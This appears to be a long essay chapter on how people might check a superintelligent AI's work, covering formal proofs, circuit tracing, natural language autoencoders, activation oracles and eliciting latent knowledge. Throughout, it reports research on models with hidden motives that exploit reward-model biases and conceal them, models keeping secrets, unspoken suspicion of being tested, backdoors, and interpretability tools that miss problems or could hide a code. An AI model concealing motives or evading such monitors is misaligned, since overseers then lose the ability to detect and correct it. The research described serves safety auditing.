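For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so that the result is another number of the same kind. Suppose the power-station firm asks for a proof that a beam's strength minus its load, both in whole tonnes, is never below zero. Under Lean's definition this is true of every beam, even one too weak for its load. The proof would be valid, but an engineer who didn't check what the minus sign meant would learn nothing about the beam from it.

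### The unit-distance problem

A result from May 2026 illustrates both kinds of checking, by people and by machine. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing give 180 such pairs, and cleverer arrangements give more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit. Park (2026) stresses in *Automation Without Understanding* that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed for mathematics.

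The construction uses class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for different purposes. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the argument to a leading journal without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

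The model surprised the experts, but some of them could follow its proof almost at once. The proof used concepts that number theorists already had but hadn't realized applied to this problem. This is good news about machine-written mathematics so far, but it is little evidence that people could follow a proof that depends on concepts nobody has.

Checking the proof by machine was harder. Park describes two attempts to write it in Lean. The first used an automated system, but Lean's library did not yet include the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholder structures. As with the beam, every formal step was correct but the definitions were empty, so Lean accepted the placeholders even though they proved nothing.

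The second team completed its version by assuming the two deepest results from class field theory without proving them. Lean therefore certified only that Erdős was wrong if those two results hold. They are century-old mathematics, so few people will worry that they are false. But including them in the theorem's statement means fewer people can read it. A schoolchild can understand Erdős's question, which needs only points, distances and counting, but a reader of the theorem has to know enough number theory to check that the class field results are stated correctly.

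### Park's argument, and a reply

Park concludes from this episode that machine proofs make human mathematicians more necessary:

1. A proof becomes knowledge that others can build on only when people understand it. The authors of the companion paper say that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument.
2. Formal checking doesn't remove this need, because people have to build the libraries and recognise when a definition is empty or a statement asks the wrong question.
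3. Such people take years to train, and only other people who have been through the training can train them.
4. The United States is letting the supply shrink. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

He adds that a neural network's circuits would be much harder to read if the network used mathematics that nobody had studied. Researchers once trained a small network on modular arithmetic and found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations, much as Llama does with months. They could recognise the method only because they already knew Fourier analysis.

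The second premise is the easiest to challenge. The first Lean attempt failed because of a gap in a library, and AI systems may soon fill such gaps themselves. They can also compare a formal statement with its informal version and report differences. Someone would then have to trust those systems, but people could have little left to read. A few hundred specialists might be enough, and Park doesn't say how many are needed.

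Go is also evidence against the fear that automation must erode human skill, since professional players became better and more inventive after machines surpassed them. Park could answer that they improved because they kept training for years and playing each other, which is what he wants mathematicians to be able to do. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, though. Go has tournaments and an audience that wants to watch people play, while universities may see less reason to pay for slow human proofs when fast machine proofs are available.

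In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that scientists will come to rely on theories the way grandmasters rely on chess engines. Even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain an engine's move, and they trust it because the engine wins. Scientists would have accurate predictions but no human explanation of why the theories hold, so they would struggle to notice where a theory stops working or to apply it by analogy elsewhere. The AlphaZero study suggests that people can avoid some of this loss of understanding if they make the effort to extract and teach what a system knows. It also shows how much effort that takes, since six researchers and four world champions made partial progress on 13 concepts.

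### Where there is no referee

The AlphaZero study scored grandmasters on their agreement with AlphaZero. Their scores would also have risen if the program had taught them bad chess. This isn't a concern in chess, because AlphaZero wins its games. But in foreign policy, a student could learn to predict a superintelligence's recommendations very accurately and still have no evidence that they were good.

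Chess games also supply many examples. Schut and colleagues could search AlphaZero's games for positions that shared a concept, and they knew the program's answer to each. But a firm building its first power station of a new type has only one design. The superintelligence could invent practice cases, but the engineers would have to trust its answers unless they could test them.

Formal proof has a similar limit outside mathematics. Park wants AI systems to put their most important claims into a form that machines can check, but he accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. For example, Lean could verify that, under a given set of equations, the stress in every beam stays below its limit, but laboratory tests would still be needed to check whether the steel obeys those equations.

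Engineering has an advantage over politics here, because much of it can be tested piece by piece. The firm can load a sample beam until it breaks. If the quantity on page 40,212 predicts the breaking point better than the usual formulas, the engineers have a reason to trust it and examples to learn from. They would have neither if the quantity described how the public will feel about the station in thirty years.

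## How far a network's computation can be taken apart

If the engineers can't test a quantity from outside, they could try to find out how the network computes it. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability, or reverse-engineering. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps: break the network into components, describe what each one does, work out how they interact, and test the resulting account by experiment. All four steps work to some extent on language models, but each loses information.

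### Why single neurons mix meanings

The obvious components are the network's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. In image models, researchers found neurons that respond to cars or to wheels. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that most neurons in language models were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

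The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three concepts: bridges, music and doubt. It can give each concept a direction, such as (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.87) for music and (−0.5, −0.87) for doubt. A passage about bridges might produce the activation (2, 0). The first neuron's value rises with bridges and falls with both music and doubt, so no single label fits it.

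The network can still distinguish the concepts if they rarely occur together. If music and doubt both occur at strength 2, their contributions add up to (−2, 0), so the second neuron is at zero, just as it would be if neither concept were present. A language model can tolerate occasional interference like this because most passages involve only a few of the concepts it represents.

### Splitting activations into features

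A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes an activation *x* and gives each of a large number of features a strength *f*, which is never negative. It then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. In the toy example, the autoencoder could rebuild (2, 0) exactly from bridges at strength 2, or from bridges at 3, music at 1 and doubt at 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

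Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One stood for genres of music that express discontent. When the researchers strengthened another, for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

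To label a feature, researchers read passages that activate it, both strongly and weakly, and look at which next words the feature makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that an AI system proposed, but generally found human labels more reliable.

### Linking features into circuits

A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how the network got from one activation to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features are computed from the network's state at one layer and used to predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add to that state. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, though the penalty has a different formula. The researchers then replaced the neurons with these features to get a more readable replacement model.

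From the replacement model they can draw an attribution graph, which explains why the model produced one particular token after one particular prompt. The graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidate next tokens. There are also error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. A link from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

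If *s* has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, *s* contributes 1 to the input of *t*. The total input to *t* is the sum of all such contributions. To make the contributions add up this way, the researchers hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word to another.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Software typically prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. People then group the remaining features that play the same role.

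### From 36 + 59 to 95

Such a graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the example outlined earlier. First, features pick out each number's last digit and rough size. Other features then respond to combinations of these, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, or a particular pair of rough sizes. These activate features for properties of the answer, such as "ends in 5" and "about 92". Together, the answer features activate one for sums ending in 95, and the model writes 95.

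The middle step has a mathematical explanation. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs from those two pairs add up to the same total as the inputs from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two pairs must pass it as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network avoids this by recognising particular pairs first.

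Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by reversing the sign of some features. When they reversed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. It had kept the tens digit and given the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the calculation each feature affected, but it was less reliable for predicting exactly what the model would do after a feature was reversed.

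### How much the graphs leave out

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and left 21.7% of its training target unexplained. A smaller one, for an 18-layer research model, left 11.5% unexplained. Small errors can build up from layer to layer. When the researchers ran the replacement model built from the smaller transcoder on its own, its most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time, in a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily.

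In one example graph that Ameisen and colleagues measured, features and words supplied about 80% of the important inputs to the graph's nodes, and error nodes supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the prompt. In other cases, error nodes hid nearly everything. When someone asked Claude in garbled spelling for a program to steal passwords, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show why Claude refused.

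Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude answered B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how Claude had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention to the graphs by explaining it through pairs of interacting features. Five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the original method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

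Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are all successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they examined, they could see that Claude had chosen a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

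### The labour for a million tokens

Anthropic said in March 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing that picture can take longer.

A person can read one million tokens in about 50 hours. If each token needed its own graph and each graph took three hours, understanding the computation behind all one million tokens would take three million hours, or 1,500 working years. If one graph could explain 40 tokens, about 30 words, the total would fall to 75,000 hours, or nearly 38 working years.

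Even the larger figure is probably too low. The prompts in these studies were short, but the last token of a long transcript can depend on anything that came before it. A million tokens form about 500 billion pairs, and attention can link the tokens in any pair. A more capable model would probably have more features to label. The estimate also assumes that three hours are enough, but the researchers failed to reach a satisfying explanation for three-quarters of prompts.

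On the other hand, nobody needs a graph for every token. Many tokens are predictable, and Lindsey and colleagues note that much of any graph is "boring", such as features that merely register that a prompt is about numbers. Circuits also recur, so someone who has understood how Claude adds 36 and 59 doesn't have to start again with 46 and 39. If a conclusion depended on a thousand important tokens, analysing them at the same rate would take 3,000 hours, which ten people could do in less than two months. But they would have to know which thousand tokens mattered, and if the system was hiding something, those tokens might look no different from the rest.

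### What the hardness results show

The labour would matter less if software could find the circuits. The usual goal is to find the smallest part of a network that reproduces some behaviour. A network with only 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible parts, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Some problems, such as sorting a list, can be solved far faster than by trying every possibility. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses complexity theory to study whether finding circuits is one of them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites that paper for the conclusion that finding the smallest circuit is intractable, meaning that probably no method is fast on every network.

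Researchers therefore use approximate methods, but these may face the same problem. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports a proof that understanding a system's circuits can't be reliably approximated either.

These results concern the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a long list of towns is also intractable in general, but delivery firms find good routes every day. Training may make networks regular enough that their circuits are fairly easy to find, but the theorems don't show whether it does. Under standard assumptions, they do rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network. This limit applies to any computer, so a superintelligence couldn't supply such a method either.

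People can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of "minimal" and illustrates them with a toy network that has two on/off inputs, *a* and *b*, and six components. Component 1 copies *b*. Components 2 and 3 both copy *a*. Components 4 and 5 are on when exactly one of the inputs is on, and component 6 is always off. The network's output is on when an odd number of components are on, which happens exactly when *b* is on.

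| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 |

The lower grades take much less computation to find. For a network with a million components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 20 tests, while finding a locally minimal one can take up to about a trillion. Each test can be slow, especially if it must prove that the circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues obtained such proofs for image models commonly used in verification research. They also found that other researchers' sampling methods would have accepted circuits that stopped matching the network after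 tiny changes to the input.

The toy network also shows that more than one circuit can be correct. Component 1 alone reproduces the output, and so does either copy of *a* together with either component 4 or component 5. That makes five circuits, each of which needs all its parts to reproduce the output. Someone who found the first would conclude that the network copies *b*, while someone who found one of the others would conclude that it compares the inputs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same difficulty in language models, where different methods of analysis can give different circuits for the same behaviour.

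The circuit can also depend on how researchers define the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that one popular method finds very different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. It proposes a way to certify that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the examples.

### Finding what people can already name

In 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reported that researchers had found every known circuit in a real large language model by first specifying the whole algorithm they were looking for. This method can't find an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Attribution graphs improve on it because researchers can start from a prompt without a hypothesis. Anthropic's team used them to find that Claude plans its rhymes, although the team had set out to show that it doesn't.

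But people still rely on human concepts when they label the features, group them and decide which parts of a graph are interesting. A feature is likely to get a vague label or none if the passages that activate it have nothing obvious in common, and nobody can label an error node. If a network used xeno-representations, researchers would probably find them among these features and error nodes, mixed with ordinary transcoder failures.

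Features can also divide up familiar concepts in ways people would not. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them, but each feature was active for only some. Larger transcoders split the concept more finely.

A plausible label for a feature may be wrong. One feature represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It tends to be active just before an answer ending in 5, so the researchers first labeled it "the sum ends in 5". They corrected the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every case for a feature related to refusing requests, let alone for the quantity on page 40,212.

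### Features that accompany behaviour without causing it

A pattern that reliably appears alongside a concept may play little part in what the network does. The clearest evidence comes from Dalton's addition experiments, in which he could read the carries inside a model, but altering them seldom changed the answer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* adds that disabling randomly chosen circuits can have about the same effect as disabling the ones researchers have identified. An experiment without a random control can therefore make a circuit look more important than it is.

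The connections between features can mislead in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found strong connections between features that are never active together, so those connections never affect what the model does.

A feature can also matter for one answer and much less for another. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored it, and to keep quiet about it. One feature for those biases was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic. When the model added an unrequested verse about its own poem, suppressing the bias features cut the chance of the verse from about 48% to 12%. When it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the bias features contributed only weakly, and less than ordinary recipe features, although suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to vegetables. The feature's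 activity therefore showed that the model had a hidden motive, but not how much that motive explained a given answer.

### Whether anyone can reverse-engineer the whole network

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that people can fully interpret neural networks, and even reverse-engineer them, with about as much effort as it takes to interpret biological ones. This optimism is reasonable, because researchers can measure every number inside an artificial network and repeat any experiment as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the comparison with biology also suggests that the work might take a long time. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons, and they still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour.

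Some critics think full reverse-engineering is impossible in principle, as Hyperdimensional suggests in its argument from irreducibility. Lindsey and colleagues, who build the tools for this work, may offer more damaging evidence. They say that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If so, people could understand every feature in the graph and still be unable to take in the whole. In 2026 the most detailed accounts still cover only narrow tasks, such as Goodfire's study of how Llama adds months.

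Amodei argues that humans urgently need at least a partial understanding of how AI systems work. In April 2025 he wrote that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked. He wanted something like a medical scan, which can find a tumour without explaining the brain, and said he would bet strongly on having a reliable one within five to ten years. By his own estimates, the scan might arrive several years after the systems. Anthropic's more ambitious goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

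That deadline is still ahead, and the evidence so far is mixed. In one Anthropic exercise, a team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Orgad and colleagues also count Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit of Claude among the best-validated practical applications. But Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method was very likely to miss important safety problems. They thought that finding nothing wrong with a model should only slightly reduce suspicion of it. Reliable detection requires a much lower rate of misses.

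Other researchers want the field to aim for useful results, even if those results don't provide a full explanation. Orgad and colleagues argued in May 2026 that people should judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, citing a 2025 call by Nanda and colleagues for clearly demonstrable outcomes. They also point to AxBench, a test in which prompting or further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Even so, they think that nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve without looking inside it. The power-station firm could use their approach to check for a particular warning sign, but it would not necessarily help the engineers follow the design.

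The remaining hope is that AI will do this analysis. Most methods need a new search for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent trained to find circuits more generally. The agent removes links from a network one after another and gets a reward if the remaining circuit still reproduces the behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, it also found circuits for others it had not seen, without a new search for each. This is progress on finding circuits, but someone still has to work out what they mean. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an attempt to automate that step too, by describing activations in ordinary sentences.

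Even perfect automation would leave people with a lot to read. If an AI system explained each token of a million-token transcript in 100 words, the explanations would total 100 million words. One person would need more than three years of full-time reading to get through them, compared with 50 hours for the transcript itself.

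## Whether a model can translate its own internal states

Researchers can train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary English, instead of labelling features by hand. If these descriptions were accurate, the firm's engineers could look up what the superintelligence's network was representing when it wrote page 40,212. But nobody has a correct translation of an activation to check the descriptions against.

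### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) deal with the lack of known correct explanations by translating each explanation back into an activation. They start with three copies of one language model. The first is the target, whose activations they want to explain. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Together, the verbalizer and reconstructor form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

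Let V(h) be the verbalizer's text for an activation *h*, and R the reconstructor. Training minimises the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / L₀, where L is the NLA's error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 1 and L is 0.3, the NLA explains 0.7 of the variance.

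Untrained copies of the model can't do this, because a verbalizer that has never seen an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut off pieces of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the NLA typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

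Then the summaries are no longer needed. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into the right activation, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and each doubling of the training raised that share by roughly the same amount.

### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

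When Claude Opus 4.6 reads the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before it writes the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentions a rabbit several times. To test whether this mattered, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned the old and new versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to Claude's own activation at the line break.

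The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one comparing the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

So the explanation corresponds to something that affects the rhyme. But adding a direction for "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", even one that wasn't planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, while Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A random change had less effect.

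This is better evidence because the edit altered a reason and the answer changed accordingly. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and it apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

### What the explanations revealed and what they invented

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and often before anything in the question could have suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They would have struggled to find these examples by asking the model specific questions, because they didn't know what to ask.

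In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The NLAs also picked up signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote down any suspicion. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one explanation mentioned a test. Sampling more tokens would presumably have raised the figures, so they are more useful for comparing tests than for measuring belief. In a test that tempted Claude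 to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than Claude had expressed in writing, probably because the random tokens missed the relevant passage.

Anthropic also gave NLAs to an AI auditor investigating the model that put chocolate in soup to exploit biases in its scoring system. The auditor, which could not see the training data, found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about the model exploiting the scoring system.

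NLAs also generate false claims about the text. The explanation of the couplet quoted a line about someone wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such line. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

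These checks work because a person can compare the explanation with the passage, but nobody can check in the same way whether Claude suspected a test. Neuronpedia, which hosts NLAs for two open models, has asked for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game.

NLAs are also limited by the compute they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript much longer than ten thousand tokens. An NLA also describes what an activation contains at one point, but not the algorithm that produced it, so it could not have replaced Goodfire's study of how Llama adds months.

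### Why good reconstruction does not prove a true translation

In a two-player game, one person sees a picture and sends a written message, and the other tries to redraw the picture from the message. If they are scored only on the drawing, they can agree that "Tuesday" means a rabbit. Their messages will then produce accurate drawings but mislead anyone else who reads them.

An NLA could do the same, because nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. Training keeps the text readable by starting from readable summaries and penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far in its choice of words. In early experiments without the summary stage, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

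The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but the tests would miss one that depends on meaning. If the verbalizer mentioned a Korean king whenever an activation contained some concept without a name, the French translation would still mention the king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce a hidden code, though they have not seen one in their finished NLAs.

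False statements can be useful for reconstruction even without a code. A sentence about a king who never appears in the passage may still help the reconstructor find the activations for Korean history. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the passage and then unrelated false claims. So there is some pressure towards the truth, but it is weak. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved.

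The summaries also introduce bias. Claude wrote them by reading the text and guessing how a language model would interpret it, without seeing any activations. The verbalizer therefore starts by producing plausible statements in human concepts. If the target used a xeno-representation, the summaries would have no word for it, and the verbalizer would learn to describe it in later training only if doing so improved the reconstruction enough.

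We also don't know what the remaining 20% to 40% of the variance contains. It could be noise, information about grammar, details that don't fit into 500 tokens, or concepts that can't be put into words. We can't tell which from the fraction, because variance measures how large a part of the activation is, not how much it affects what the model does. An NLA could explain 99% of the variance and still miss an important distinction. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller models, yet it did best on four of five tests of how informative its explanations were. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

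Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model might hold information it can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it. They haven't found this to be an obstacle in their audits so far, but audits that rely on explanations would probably miss such information.

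### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA describes activations without being given a question, but an engineer may want to ask a specific one, such as whether the model expects a beam to fail. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer such questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that receives activations together with a question in English.

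The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the target had received, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle must have got it from the activations. This is impressive for a tool trained only on much simpler questions, though it still missed most of the words. Another model obeyed coded instructions without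 revealing them, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

Other results are harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can sometimes score well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. Such an oracle would tell the engineers only what they could learn by reading page 40,212 themselves. The paper proposes partial remedies, including better conversational training data and activations from several layers at once.

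The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower scores by ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. Its procedure presents the two options in both orders and averages the results, because the oracle may favour the last option.

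A "no" from an oracle also doesn't show that the information is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to report it, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### How much of the activity can be put into words

NLAs and oracles both depend on a second network that might make things up. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler method. They measure how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the network's final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

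J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

A method called the Jacobian lens uses this matrix to find, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. The J-space consists of the activations you can get by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The J-space can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers ask Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the J-space before Claude answers 8. If they replace it with "ant", Claude answers 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

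The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in an activation. Gurnee and colleagues also split Claude's representations of individual concepts, such as a sport, into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to try to change which item Claude said it was thinking of. The inside part brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. So a small part of a representation can determine what a model is able to report, which is another reason not to rely on the fraction of variance explained.

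Much of the 90% of Claude's thinking outside the J-space seems to be routine, so it isn't necessarily beyond people. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. Some information can also enter the J-space when a task calls for it. For example, Claude keeps track of the length of a line to know where to break it. That number normally stays outside the J-space, but it appears there when someone asks Claude to count the characters.

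These results are encouraging, because deliberate reasoning is what people most want to follow, and much of Claude's seems to pass through the part that can be put into words. But the lens detects only directions linked to single tokens. It would have no entry for a concept without a name, and might show it as a jumble of loosely related words. Gurnee and colleagues do find readouts they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts that take several words to name, or real content that they fail to recognise.

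A superintelligence might also rely less on words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's J-space is verbal because Claude can only write, and they predict that a model that generates images could develop a visual part of its J-space. A system that mostly designed machines might reason in shapes and forces. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypassed the J-space, just as Claude can continue a Spanish text without using it.

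In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the J-space with human working memory, which holds three or four items. The J-space has about 25 active directions at a time, but many are near-synonyms, and later analyses suggest they represent about six separate ideas. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, reports reproducing the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

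### Knowledge that people cannot check

A more basic problem would remain even if all these tools required few resources and gave consistent results. In the essay *Inaccessible information* (2020), Christiano asks how people could get a model to report information that it has and they can't check. Training a model to predict what Alice will say she is thinking is fairly easy, because her words supply the right answers. No such data exist for what she is really thinking, if that differs from what she says. The model may have both kinds of information, but training on Alice's words rewards it only for reporting what she would say.

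Christiano, Cotra and Xu turned this into a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible action. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners would see only a diamond, but the predictor may well represent the theft, because it has to account for the screen to predict the picture.

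The owners therefore train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A direct translator, which reports the predictor's information about the diamond, would do as well on those cases as a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

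| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | It is there | It is there |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows an empty case | It is gone | It is gone |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows the thief's picture | It is gone | It is there |

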